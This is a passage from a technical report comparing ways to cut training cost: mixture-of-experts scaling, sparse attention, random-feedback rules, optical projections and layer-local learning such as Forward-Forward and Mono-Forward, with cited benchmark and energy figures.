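The matrices are dense but can be small. If a GPU processes 8,192 tokens at a time, each of Ultra's experts receives about 352 of them on average. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, measured matrix products like these on NVIDIA's B200 chips. They found that treating the experts' work as one large matrix product can overestimate the chip's efficiency by up to a factor of ten. So a GPU can use its fast matrix units on dense blocks, but it needs large groups of tokens to get near full speed.

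### Operations saved at equal loss

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison with dense models in *Towards Greater Leverage*. Working at the Chinese company Ant Group, they trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. They measured efficiency leverage, which is how many times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture of experts.

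The leverage rose as the fraction of active experts fell, all the way down to the lowest fraction tested, 0.8%. It also rose with the training budget. The size of the experts mattered too, and the best were fairly small. The fitted law is

leverage = (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.0761 · log C + 0.0167 · (log G)² − 0.117 · log G),

where A is the fraction of experts that are active, C is the compute budget, and G is twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. With logarithms to base 10 for C and base 2 for G, the formula reproduces the team's headline prediction. At A = 3.1%, G = 12 and 10²² operations, the leverage is 7.2. It is 4.6 at 10²⁰ operations and would be 11.5 at 10²⁴, but the experiments stopped at 3 × 10²⁰. The constant 0.016 stands for diminishing returns. Even with an unlimited number of experts, the leverage at 10²² operations would stay below about 15.

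The team then tested the prediction at a larger scale by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but by the last 100 billion tokens the losses differed by less than 0.01. On a broad set of benchmarks, the mixture of experts averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. If the losses are equal, the mixture of experts needed 7.2 times fewer operations, which is the ratio of the models' active parameters. If its loss was worse by the full 0.01 at a loss near 2, the factor would fall to about 6.5 under Kaplan's law.

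A 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones disappeared beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study's fixed dataset. At the same compute, a mixture of experts does best with fewer active parameters and more training tokens than a dense model, so training both on the same limited text leaves the mixture of experts undertrained.

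In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple looked for the best fraction of inactive experts. When they fixed the compute and let the total number of parameters grow, the loss kept falling as that fraction rose. The best fraction was below 100% only when they also fixed the total number of parameters, as limited memory would force a developer to do. In that case, a larger compute budget favoured using more of the experts for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits such results more closely than Abnar's formula by adding factors such as the number of active parameters and the size of the experts.

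It is unclear whether the advantage keeps growing at frontier scale. Under Tian's law, it grows as a power of compute. In the Apple experiments, the benefit of more inactive experts was about the same at every compute budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts changes the constants in the scaling law but not the exponents, which would make the advantage a fixed multiple. On either view, the advantage persists at larger scale.

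Comparisons at equal loss may also slightly overstate how good these models are. Abnar and colleagues found that performance on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge tracked pretraining loss whatever the fraction of inactive experts. But on reading comprehension, models with more inactive experts did worse than denser ones at the same loss. The researchers suspect the cause is the smaller amount of computation per token. Letting the models write out their reasoning helped mixtures of experts more than dense models of similar active size.

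### Memory, communication and uneven routing

Idle experts still take up memory. With 32-bit master weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps, each parameter takes 12 bytes, so Ultra's 550 billion parameters take 6.6 TB. That would fill at least 37 B200 GPUs before counting activations. A dense model with 55 billion parameters needs a tenth as much memory. It is fairer to compare models of equal loss, and Ant Group's mixture of experts had 2.9 times as many weights as the dense model it matched in loss.

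No single chip can hold all the experts, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, in both the forward and backward passes. NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron 3 Super* that this traffic grows with the width of the token's data times the number of active experts. To reduce it, NVIDIA compresses tokens before sending them to the experts. In Ultra, 22 experts each receive 2,048 numbers per token, which creates the same traffic as sending the full 8,192 numbers to 5.5 experts. DeepSeek instead has chips compute on some data while they send the rest.

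Sarkar and colleagues used servers with eight GPUs each. Spreading the experts over more GPUs helped within a server but hurt across servers, where the connections are slower.

If uneven routing sends one chip's experts twice the average number of tokens, the other chips have to wait for it at the end of the layer. Balance also affects learning, because an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Tian and colleagues found that mixtures of experts need larger batches than dense models when compute budgets are large, and that poor balance raised the loss and made larger experts preferable. The overloaded expert in Ultra shows that imbalance persists at scale.

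### From operations to chip time

Sarkar and colleagues estimated these overheads by fitting a scaling law to about 150 mixture-of-experts runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and combining it with a model of how fast real chips would train each design. The design with the most inactive parameters was always best when compute was counted in operations. But on 512 GPUs, it took 1.7 times as long per operation as the design with the fewest. Splitting the experts into smaller ones slowed training further, to as much as 2.66 times as long per operation.

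When the researchers fixed the number of chips and days, the best fraction of inactive parameters was between about 91.5% and 96.3%. For 256 GPUs and 20 days, they selected a model with 14.5 billion active parameters, about 4.4% of the total, which would run at 12.4% of the chips' peak speed. A denser design would complete 58% more operations in the same time but end with a higher loss, so the extra inactive parameters more than made up for the slowdown.

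The team checked the method by training four of the designs, the largest with 250 billion total parameters. The measured speeds matched the predicted order. One design led for much of the run when compared by operations, and another led toward the end when compared by chip time, as predicted. But the curves were close enough that noise could explain part of the difference.

The study has no dense baseline, so it does not show how much time mixture of experts saves over dense training, but other figures allow a rough estimate. If a mixture of experts ran at 12.4% of peak and a dense model at 35%, the low end of Pedersen and colleagues' healthy range, a 7.2-fold saving in operations would shrink to about 2.5-fold in chip time. If the dense model ran at 50%, the high end, the saving would be 1.8-fold. The true figure depends heavily on the software, and these numbers come from different models.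 Still, the estimated saving is larger than 4-bit arithmetic has delivered. The scaling studies did not measure electricity, but a chip waiting for data still draws power, so the energy saving is probably closer to the time saving than to the saving in operations.

### The token pairs that sparse attention skips

In ordinary attention, each token is compared with every earlier token. A text of 8,192 tokens has about 34 million pairs, and one of 65,536 tokens has about 2.1 billion. A text eight times as long takes 64 times as many comparisons, or eight times as many per token. The formula C = 6ND leaves out these comparisons because the products that compute them contain no weights.

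Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, a design from DeepSeek known as NSA, replaced the full comparison with three smaller ones:

- The token looks at summaries of the whole text so far. Each one condenses 32 neighbouring tokens, and a new one starts every 16 tokens.
- The scores of those summaries show which parts of the text matter most. The token then looks at 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full detail.
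- The token also looks at the 512 most recent tokens.

The number of comparisons for one token depends on how much text precedes it:

| Tokens so far | Full attention | Summaries | Selected tokens | Recent tokens | NSA total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 512 | 1,024 | 512 | 2,048 | 4.0× |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 | 2,560 | 6.4× |
| 32,768 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 | 3,584 | 9.1× |
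| 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 | 5,632 | 11.6× |

Training processes every position in a text, and the average position has half the text before it. The average reduction is therefore about 9.1-fold for texts of 65,536 tokens and only 2.3-fold for texts of 8,192. The reduction can never exceed 16-fold, because the summaries still grow with the text.

NSA selects tokens in blocks because GPUs process blocks efficiently, as they do whole expert matrices, and because important tokens tend to be next to each other. On eight A100 GPUs at 65,536 tokens, NSA's attention ran 9.0 times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass. These figures cover attention alone, so training the whole model speeds up by less.

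### Accuracy and speed in training

Yuan and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with NSA and one with full attention, on about 270 billion tokens. Each had 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The NSA model had lower loss throughout. It averaged 45.6% on nine general benchmarks, against 44.3% for full attention, and 46.9% on long documents, against 43.7%. Differences this small could be noise, but NSA at least did not lose accuracy. The main training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, the length at which NSA saves the least, and moved to 32,000 tokens only afterwards.

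Two other ways of choosing blocks did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model. One trained a separate predictor of which blocks matter, and the other used a fixed rule. NSA needs neither because it chooses blocks by the scores of their summaries. The model already uses those scores to compute its output, so they receive ordinary gradients.

MoBA, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also picks whole blocks of text, but larger ones. Choosing them takes less work, though the chip makes more unnecessary comparisons. In *Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies* (2025), neighbouring tokens all use the blocks that the first of them selected, because NSA's own routine leaves part of the GPU unused.

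Training on very long texts needs many GPUs, and sparse attention can divide the work among them unequally. Li, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (*MTraining*, 2025) found that the busiest of eight GPUs could have almost twice the average load. The important pairs of tokens tend to lie along diagonals of the grid of all pairs (tokens a fixed distance apart) and in columns (single tokens that many others attend to). To balance the load, the team divided the grid among the GPUs in diagonal stripes. They extended models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to texts of 512,000 tokens on 32 A100s, and the models did as well as the baselines or better on long-text benchmarks. Training was up to 6 times as fast as with full attention, compared with about 2.3 times for sparse attention without the balancing.

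These runs continued the training of finished models, a phase that is usually a small part of total training time. Li and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's long-text phase at about 5% of its pretraining GPU time, so making that phase six times faster would save about 4% of the total.

DeepSeek has since moved long texts into the main run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model trained on 45 trillion tokens in sequences of 64,000, with sparse attention from the start. At that length, full attention would need about eight times as many comparisons per token as at 8,000. Sparse attention let DeepSeek train on longer texts, but it did not necessarily make the run cheaper than an ordinary one. DeepSeek did not report a full-attention version of the same model, so the 27-billion-parameter pair remains the better evidence on accuracy.

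### Models that use them

Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. The newest DeepSeek and NVIDIA models are among them, as are Kimi-K2.6 from Moonshot AI, GLM-5.1 from Zhipu AI and Qwen-3.5 from Alibaba:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
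| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10.0% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |

Sarkar and colleagues' best range corresponds to an active share of 3.7–8.5%. Three of these models fall inside it, and the others are fairly close. This suggests that the developers faced similar hardware limits, even though their chips and software differ.

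Sparse attention designs vary more. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, some of the model's layers compress the earlier text fourfold and then select from it. Others compress it 128-fold and attend to all the resulting entries, about 8,000 for a million tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro needs 27% of its predecessor's operations to generate a token after a million tokens of text, although it has more active parameters. This figure is for using the model, not for training it. In Super and Ultra, NVIDIA replaced most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of comparing pairs of tokens.

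Companies that keep their models closed publish less about their designs, so it is harder to tell how widely they use either method.

### An alternative to dense training, but not to backpropagation

Both methods leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Every expert that runs goes through the usual forward and backward passes. The one new limitation is that the gradient is computed with the choice of experts fixed, so it shows how to improve the experts that ran and how heavily to weight them, but not whether an idle expert would have done better. Sparse attention has the same limitation when it chooses blocks of text.

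Mixture of experts is strictly an alternative to dense training, since most weights are not used for a given token. It changes the network's architecture, while the later methods in this report try to change how a network learns. That makes it easy to combine with lower-precision numbers, and DeepSeek-V3 and Ultra use both.

The method has clearly been used in very large runs. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below NVIDIA's frontier range. The evidence that the method beats dense training at that size is indirect, because the largest dense model in the comparisons above had 6.1 billion parameters. Competing developers have all chosen mixtures of experts, which suggests that these models did better in the developers' own tests, but they are also cheaper to serve to users, which alone could justify the choice. A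 direct comparison would take a lot of computation, since at a leverage of seven, a dense model as good as V4-Pro would need about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

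## Sending errors back through fixed random connections

When a network makes a mistake, the training algorithm has to work out how much each weight contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it exactly, by computing each layer's error signal from that of the layer above:

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(aₗ).

Each unit in layer l sums its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the total. The list aₗ holds those totals, and δₗ holds the rate at which the loss changes with each one. Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the transposed weight matrix of the layer above, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The matrix product in the formula is Dgrad, written for a single token. Wgrad then multiplies δₗ by the layer's inputs to get the weight gradient.

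Two features of this formula have led researchers to look for alternatives. One is that the backward pass needs an exact copy of the forward weights. This is easy on a GPU, where both passes read the same memory. But in a brain, each connection that carries signals forward would need a partner of equal strength to carry errors back. Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, describe this as practically impossible for real neurons. Copying weights exactly is also awkward for chips that store them as physical quantities.

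The other feature is that a layer can't compute its error signal until every layer above it has computed its own. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this backward locking in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, and want to remove it so that many layers can update at once.

### Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the transposed weights with a random matrix B of the same shape, which never changes:

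δₗ = (Bₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ φ′(aₗ).

Feedback alignment sends errors back through a fixed random matrix B instead of the transpose of the forward weights W. This removes the copying of weights but saves no arithmetic, because B has as many entries as W. Errors must still be computed one layer at a time.

Arild Nøkland's direct feedback alignment, from the same year, removes the waiting too. It multiplies the error at the network's output, e, by a separate random matrix for each layer:

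δₗ = (Bₗ e) ⊙ φ′(aₗ).

All layers can then compute their error signals at the same time. The random projection replaces Dgrad, but the forward pass and Wgrad remain, so the machine still has to store the activations. Even if the random projections required no computation, the method would cut operations by at most a third.

Direct feedback alignment could save more time by running the layers' backward passes in parallel. Lin and colleagues report that the backward pass of a small image classifier, ResNet-32, takes 3.45 milliseconds per update with backpropagation and 0.24 with direct feedback alignment. But the second figure is the time for the slowest layer alone, which assumes that each layer has its own hardware, and neither figure includes the forward pass. Large training runs already fill much of the time that chips would spend waiting for other layers by giving them other batches to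 work on.

### Why the weights come to match the random matrix

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows how random feedback can teach a network. The output is w₂ · w₁ · x, and both x and the target are 1. The lower weight w₁ starts at 0, the upper weight w₂ starts at −0.5, and the fixed feedback weight b is 1. The learning rate is 0.1.

At first the output is 0, so the error is −1. Backpropagation would multiply the error by w₂ and lower w₁, which is correct, because two negative weights give a positive output. Feedback alignment multiplies the error by b instead and raises w₁, which makes the output worse:

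| Updates | Lower weight w₁ | Upper weight w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Changes to the upper weight, w₂, fix this. Each update to w₂ is the error times the hidden unit's activity, which is now positive because w₁ is. The output is too low, so w₂ rises. After ten updates w₂ has the same sign as b, and from then on the updates to w₁ go in the right direction.

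In a larger network, the lower weights W₁ change by −η B e xᵀ, where η is the learning rate. This shifts the hidden activity for the same input by −η‖x‖² B e. The next update to the upper weights W₂ multiplies the error by the hidden activity, so it contains the term η²‖x‖² e eᵀ Bᵀ. If the errors point in all directions about equally often, e eᵀ averages out to a multiple of the identity matrix, and W₂ drifts towards Bᵀ. The random feedback signal therefore comes to approximate the true one. *Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) describes the same process, in which aligned weights lead to aligned gradients and so to learning.

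Cheon and colleagues measured the angle between the two sets of weights in a network with 100 hidden units. It started near 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated random weights, and fell clearly during training, even when the inputs were noise and the labels were random. Training on noise first also improved later results on CIFAR-10, where a two-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy with feedback alignment after noise training, compared with 50.5% without it and 54.0% with backpropagation.

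### Target propagation

Target propagation also avoids copied weights, but it sends desired activities down the network instead of errors. Each layer has a second set of weights, which learns to reconstruct the layer's input from its output. Running the correct answer backward through these learned inverses gives every layer a target, and each layer adjusts its forward weights to get closer to its own target. In a classifier, every picture of a dog has the same correct answer, so the plain version pushes the lower layers to respond identically to all dogs. The inverses are also imperfect. Difference target propagation corrects for both problems by using only the change that the inverse g predicts:

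ĥₗ = hₗ + g(ĥₗ₊₁) − g(hₗ₊₁),

where h is a layer's activity and ĥ its target. If the upper layer already matches its target, the last two terms cancel and the lower layer has nothing to change. The targets still travel down one layer at a time, and training the inverses adds arithmetic, so the method was never a likely way to save compute.

### Results on ImageNet

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) reported the first test of these rules on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Several of the rules had come close to backpropagation on simpler image sets. On ImageNet, feedback alignment classified 6.9% of the test images correctly and the best version of target propagation 1.7%, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation and 0.1% for guessing. Even backpropagation scored low because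 the networks lacked the shared weights of ordinary image models, which a brain could not have. The researchers cautioned that more tuning might help the other rules.

In one study, direct feedback alignment could not run because its feedback matrices did not fit in 16 GB of GPU memory. The network's first layer has about 150,000 outputs, so with 1,000 classes that layer's feedback matrix alone holds 150 million numbers.

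Newer work has raised the scores without closing the gap. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, tested both random-feedback rules on standard image networks, and Lin and colleagues tested direct feedback alignment along with a version that learns its feedback. The table gives the best accuracy in percent for each method:

| Study | Network | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Direct feedback alignment | Learned feedback |
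|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartunov and colleagues | no shared weights | 28.6 | 6.9 | out of memory | – |
| Boeshertz and colleagues | AlexNet | 56.6 | 20.2 | 26.2 | – |
| Boeshertz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 68.2 | 27.4 | 17.6 | – |
| Lin and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 69.2 | – | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, a small transformer | 73.6 | – | 0.7 | 66.3 |

Boeshertz and colleagues found that random feedback makes a network's successive updates similar to one another. They compared the gradients of 100 consecutive updates in a network with four convolutional layers. The gradients pointed in almost 100 independent directions under backpropagation, but in only 12 under feedback alignment by the end of training. The weights then change in too few directions to keep aligning. Muon, an optimizer that gives every direction in an update the same size, raised this network's accuracy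 on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 69.8%. Adding random noise to the updates did not help, so the extra directions have to come from the learning signal.

Lin and colleagues blame the fixed matrix. In backpropagation, the feedback path to a layer depends on which units above it are active, so it changes with every input. They replaced each random matrix with a small network that learns to predict the correct label from that layer's activity, and took the feedback from that network's derivative. This moves away from random feedback and towards giving each layer its own objective. They split their ImageNet networks into only three parts and used ordinary backpropagation inside each. Using more parts lets more of the work run in parallel but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 scored 68.0% with backpropagation, 55.4% with learned feedback in four parts and 50.5% in sixteen.

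Accuracy can also make random feedback look better than it is. In *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) trained a small network with two residual blocks on CIFAR-10. It reached 60.7% accuracy with backpropagation, 34.5% with feedback alignment and 29.7% with direct feedback alignment. When they trained only the input and output layers and left the blocks at their random starting values, it reached 34.9%. Neither random-feedback rule gained accuracy from training the blocks, even though their average gradient alignment was positive, at 0.48 and 0.19 respectively. The average can also hide large differences between layers. In a four-block network trained with feedback alignment, gradient alignment was 0.95 in the top block and 0.01 in the bottom one.

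### Transformers in 2020

Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, argued that image recognition is a poor test of the method. They tried it on eight tasks, and it matched backpropagation on some, including when training two systems that predict which adverts people click.

Language was harder. The team trained a six-layer transformer for 20 passes over about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Backpropagation reached a perplexity of 29.8. Direct feedback alignment reached 52.0 when it sent the random signal to the end of each transformer block and used backpropagation inside the block, and 93.3 when it sent the signal to every sub-layer. Models with only shallow training scored above 400, so the method had clearly taught the network something.

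The logarithms of the first two perplexities give losses of 3.39 and 3.95, a gap of 16%. Under Kaplan's law, closing that gap would take about 21 times the compute. The law is only a rough guide for a model this small, but a saving of a third could not make up for such a gap. Tuning the optimizer had already brought the perplexity down from 95 to 52, and the researchers expected more tuning to help.

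### Random projections with light

The case for direct feedback alignment is stronger if something other than a GPU does the random projection. Light can do it with almost no digital computation. When a laser beam passes through a material that scatters it many times, the outgoing pattern is the incoming pattern multiplied by a large random matrix. Nobody needs to know or store the matrix, because the algorithm only requires that it stay the same.

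Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, built this into a training system using an optical unit from LightOn. Tiny mirrors imprint the output error on a light beam, and a camera records the result. Each mirror can only be on or off, so the system first rounds each error value to −1, 0 or 1. The paper has since appeared in PNAS, according to a blog post by co-author Igor Carron.

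The largest language model had 1.07 billion parameters. About 330 million of them received the optical signal directly, at the end of each transformer block. A GPU did the forward pass and the weight updates, and carried the signal backward within each block. It also trained the last block and the output layer with exact gradients.

The team chose the training settings that worked best in the first 30 minutes of optical training and used them for every method. Backpropagation and direct feedback alignment on a GPU ended at about the same training loss. The optical version learned more slowly and ended at a higher loss, a little under 4.0, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among the 1,016 possible tokens. A GPU simulation that also rounded errors to three values gave nearly the same curve as the optical version, so the rounding probably explains most of the difference. The researchers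 also ran backpropagation with settings chosen for it, and they acknowledged that the optical result was still far from benchmark performance.

The experiment is a weak test of quality. The model saw only 24 tokens at a time and trained on 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, while a model this size needs about 21 billion by the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. The model trained with backpropagation soon began to memorise this small dataset, and the optical model had the lowest loss on held-out dialogue only because it learned more slowly.

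### What the 30 watts leaves out

The optical unit performs up to 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. That is more than an H100's peak, but the two rates are not comparable because the optical unit's operations are multiplications by a matrix that nobody can choose, with three-valued inputs and 8-bit outputs. Each projection also takes four passes, which cuts the useful rate to about 375 trillion operations per second.

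The headline rate also assumes the largest possible projection, with about a million inputs and two million outputs, but the language model needed only 2,040 of each. The unit takes about as long for a small projection as for a fairly large one, so in that experiment it did about 6 billion operations per second, roughly 1/250,000 of that rate. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for backpropagation.

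The 30 watts covers only the optical unit, including its laser, camera and electronics. Wang and colleagues measured 27 W for the unit. The computer beside it drew 474 W when busy and 77 W while waiting for the optical unit. If the computer was busy for 2 of the 20 hours, the optical run used about 2.9 kWh, compared with about 0.9 kWh for the backpropagation run.

The optical unit saved energy on a network that suited the hardware, a fully connected one with 100 layers of 4,200 units. The team measured 26.1 joules per training example with backpropagation, 21.6 with direct feedback alignment on the GPU and 19.6 with the optical unit. More than two thirds of the saving came from the algorithm and the rest from the optical unit. The team measured energy over a fixed number of steps, not the energy needed to reach a given loss. If training a language model this way saved the same 25%, a loss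 about 1.4% higher than with backpropagation would cancel the saving under Kaplan's scaling law.

The researchers argue that optical training will become faster than GPU training as models grow, because the time for an optical projection barely depends on its size, while the time on a GPU grows with the square of it. But at 10,000 inputs and outputs, optical training took 1.9 times as long as the same algorithm on a GPU alone. Nemotron 3 Ultra represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so its projections would be slightly smaller than the 10,000 in that test. Every token also needs its own projection. The language experiment managed about 800 projections per second, while each GPU in Hu's 16-bit baseline processed 18,812 tokens per second. Matching one such GPU would take 23 optical units, drawing about 620 W in total. Faster cameras are on sale and would reduce the number of units needed.

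## Training each layer on its own objective

Random feedback changes the path that errors take, but every layer still depends on an error measured at the network's output. Local learning gives each layer, or each block of several layers, its own loss. The layer or block computes that loss from its own output, updates its weights and passes its output to the next one. No error passes back to the layer or block before it, so the machine can discard its activations as soon as it has updated. It can update before the layers above it have run, but it still needs its input from the layers below.

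Training each layer on its own objective cuts arithmetic by at most a third. The gradient stops at the layer's input, so Dgrad is unnecessary and only two of backpropagation's three matrix products remain. Computing the local loss then adds some work back. A block of several layers trained on one objective still needs Dgrad internally, so it saves almost nothing.

### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton proposed Forward-Forward in 2022. It replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. To train a network on handwritten digits, for example, the software makes two copies of a picture of a 7. It writes the correct label into an empty corner of one copy and a wrong label, such as 3, into the same corner of the other (*Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward*, 2023).

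Each layer has a score called goodness, which is the sum of its squared activities. The layer tries to raise its goodness above a threshold θ for the real copy and lower it below θ for the false one. Its loss is

ln(1 + e^(θ − g₊)) + ln(1 + e^(g₋ − θ)),

where g₊ is the goodness for the real copy and g₋ the goodness for the false one. Suppose θ is 2 and a layer of three units responds to the real copy with activities 1, 1.5 and 0.5, a goodness of 3.5. It responds to the false copy with 1, 0.5 and 1, a goodness of 2.25. The real copy adds 0.20 to the loss and the false copy 0.83, so the update mainly lowers the false copy's goodness, which is still on the wrong side of the threshold.

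The layer then scales its activity vector to length 1 before passing it on. The real copy's activities become 0.53, 0.80 and 0.27. Without this step, the next layer could tell the copies apart by the vector's length alone, as *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains, and would not need to learn much else.

Using the trained network takes more computation than usual because it must run once for each possible label. For each run, the software writes a different label into the corner and adds up the goodness over the layers (*On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025)). The label with the highest total is the answer.

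Forward-Forward does more arithmetic per image than backpropagation, with four matrix products per layer (two forward passes and two Wgrad products) instead of three. It also still uses gradients, because each layer must compute how its goodness changes with its weights. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) see this as an obstacle to training physical devices such as optical networks. In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, they replace the gradient inside each layer with an estimate from forward passes.

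### Cascaded-Forward, Mono-Forward and NoProp

Cascaded-Forward attaches a predictor to each block of a convolutional network and trains it to identify the correct class. The basic version trains only the predictors and leaves the blocks at their random starting weights. A variant first trains the blocks with direct feedback alignment.

*Mono-Forward* (Gong, Li and Abdulla, 2025) drops the false data and needs only one forward pass. Each layer multiplies its activities by a small learned matrix to get one score per class, and trains on the ordinary classification loss. The gradient passes through that matrix into the layer's own weights and stops there.

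The change came from an experiment on why Forward-Forward does worse than backpropagation. Gong and colleagues kept Forward-Forward's objective but let errors travel through the whole network, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 48.6% to 50.1%, compared with 58.4% for backpropagation. Comparing the correct label with all nine wrong ones raised accuracy to 53.3%. In this shallow network, most of the gap came from the objective and little from keeping errors local.

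Block-wise learning splits a network into a few blocks of several layers. *MAN++* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. Each block has an auxiliary network that turns the block's output into a prediction, and the error of that prediction trains both the block and its auxiliary network. The developer discards the auxiliary networks after training.

NoProp, which Qinyu Li, Yee Whye Teh and Razvan Pascanu proposed in 2025, borrows from diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise. Each block learns to recover the correct label from the picture and a noisy version of that label. Adding noise to a label doesn't require running the network, so a block can train without first running the blocks below it. The trained network starts from pure noise, and its blocks turn it into a label one after another.

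All of these methods use gradients somewhere:

| Method | What trains separately | Local objective | Where gradients flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | each layer | high goodness for real data, low for false data | within one layer |
| Cascaded-Forward | each predictor | correct class | within the predictor |
| Mono-Forward | each layer | correct class | through the score matrix and one layer |
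| Block-wise learning | each block | usually the whole network's objective | through the auxiliary network and the whole block |
| NoProp | each block | recovering the label from noise | through the whole block |

### The 41% energy result

The most quoted efficiency figures for these methods come from *Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025), in which Mono-Forward used up to 41% less energy than backpropagation and trained up to 34% faster, with higher accuracy. Spyra measured power with the GPU's own sensors instead of estimating it from operation counts, and tuned both methods with the same software.

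Both maximum figures come from training one network, with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Mono-Forward used about 10% more energy than backpropagation and took 18% longer.

Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, later repeated the comparison in almost 1,000 runs on an NVIDIA A100. They gave each method 50 tuning trials and sampled the power five times a second. One set of runs gave Mono-Forward about as many passes over the data as backpropagation had used. In another, both methods trained until they stopped improving. The table gives Mono-Forward's energy use and accuracy relative to backpropagation:

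| Data and hidden layers | Original energy | Original accuracy | Energy, equal passes | Accuracy, equal passes | Energy, full training | Accuracy, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,000 | −13% | +0.1 points | −2% | −0.2 points | 3.6× | +0.2 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2 × 1,000 | +10% | +0.5 | −4% | −0.5 | 4.0× | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 2,000 | −41% | +1.2 | −20% | −1.1 | 3.2× | +3.9 |
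| CIFAR-100, 3 × 2,000 | −12% | +0.4 | −12% | 0.0 | 3.8× | +5.0 |

When both methods make the same number of passes, Mono-Forward's largest energy saving is half the original 41%, and it loses some accuracy. When both are fully trained, it is more accurate than backpropagation on the two CIFAR sets but uses more than three times the energy, because it needs 3.5 to 4.5 times as many passes to finish. The original saving presumably depended on when each run stopped. A pass takes about the same time with either method, so a run that finished 34% sooner probably made about a third fewer passes.

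The equal-pass runs also show that doing less arithmetic doesn't save energy in proportion. Mono-Forward trains its layers one after another, so on CIFAR-10 it spent 13 passes on each of four stages, while backpropagation updated every layer in all 52 passes. Measured by matrix products, Mono-Forward did about 30% as much arithmetic as backpropagation, but it used only 20% less energy and took nearly the same time, about four minutes.

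The GPU was busy only 11.5% of the time on average with backpropagation and 6% with Mono-Forward. On CIFAR-10, it drew 77 W with backpropagation and 63 W with Mono-Forward. A chip in a large training run draws several hundred watts and spends far more of its time computing, so these percentages are a poor guide to such a run. Spyra and Dzwinel expect the difference in power to narrow on busier hardware.

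The other two methods were worse. Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation, and Cascaded-Forward used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much. Cascaded-Forward with random blocks also lost 18.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Why Mono-Forward was more accurate

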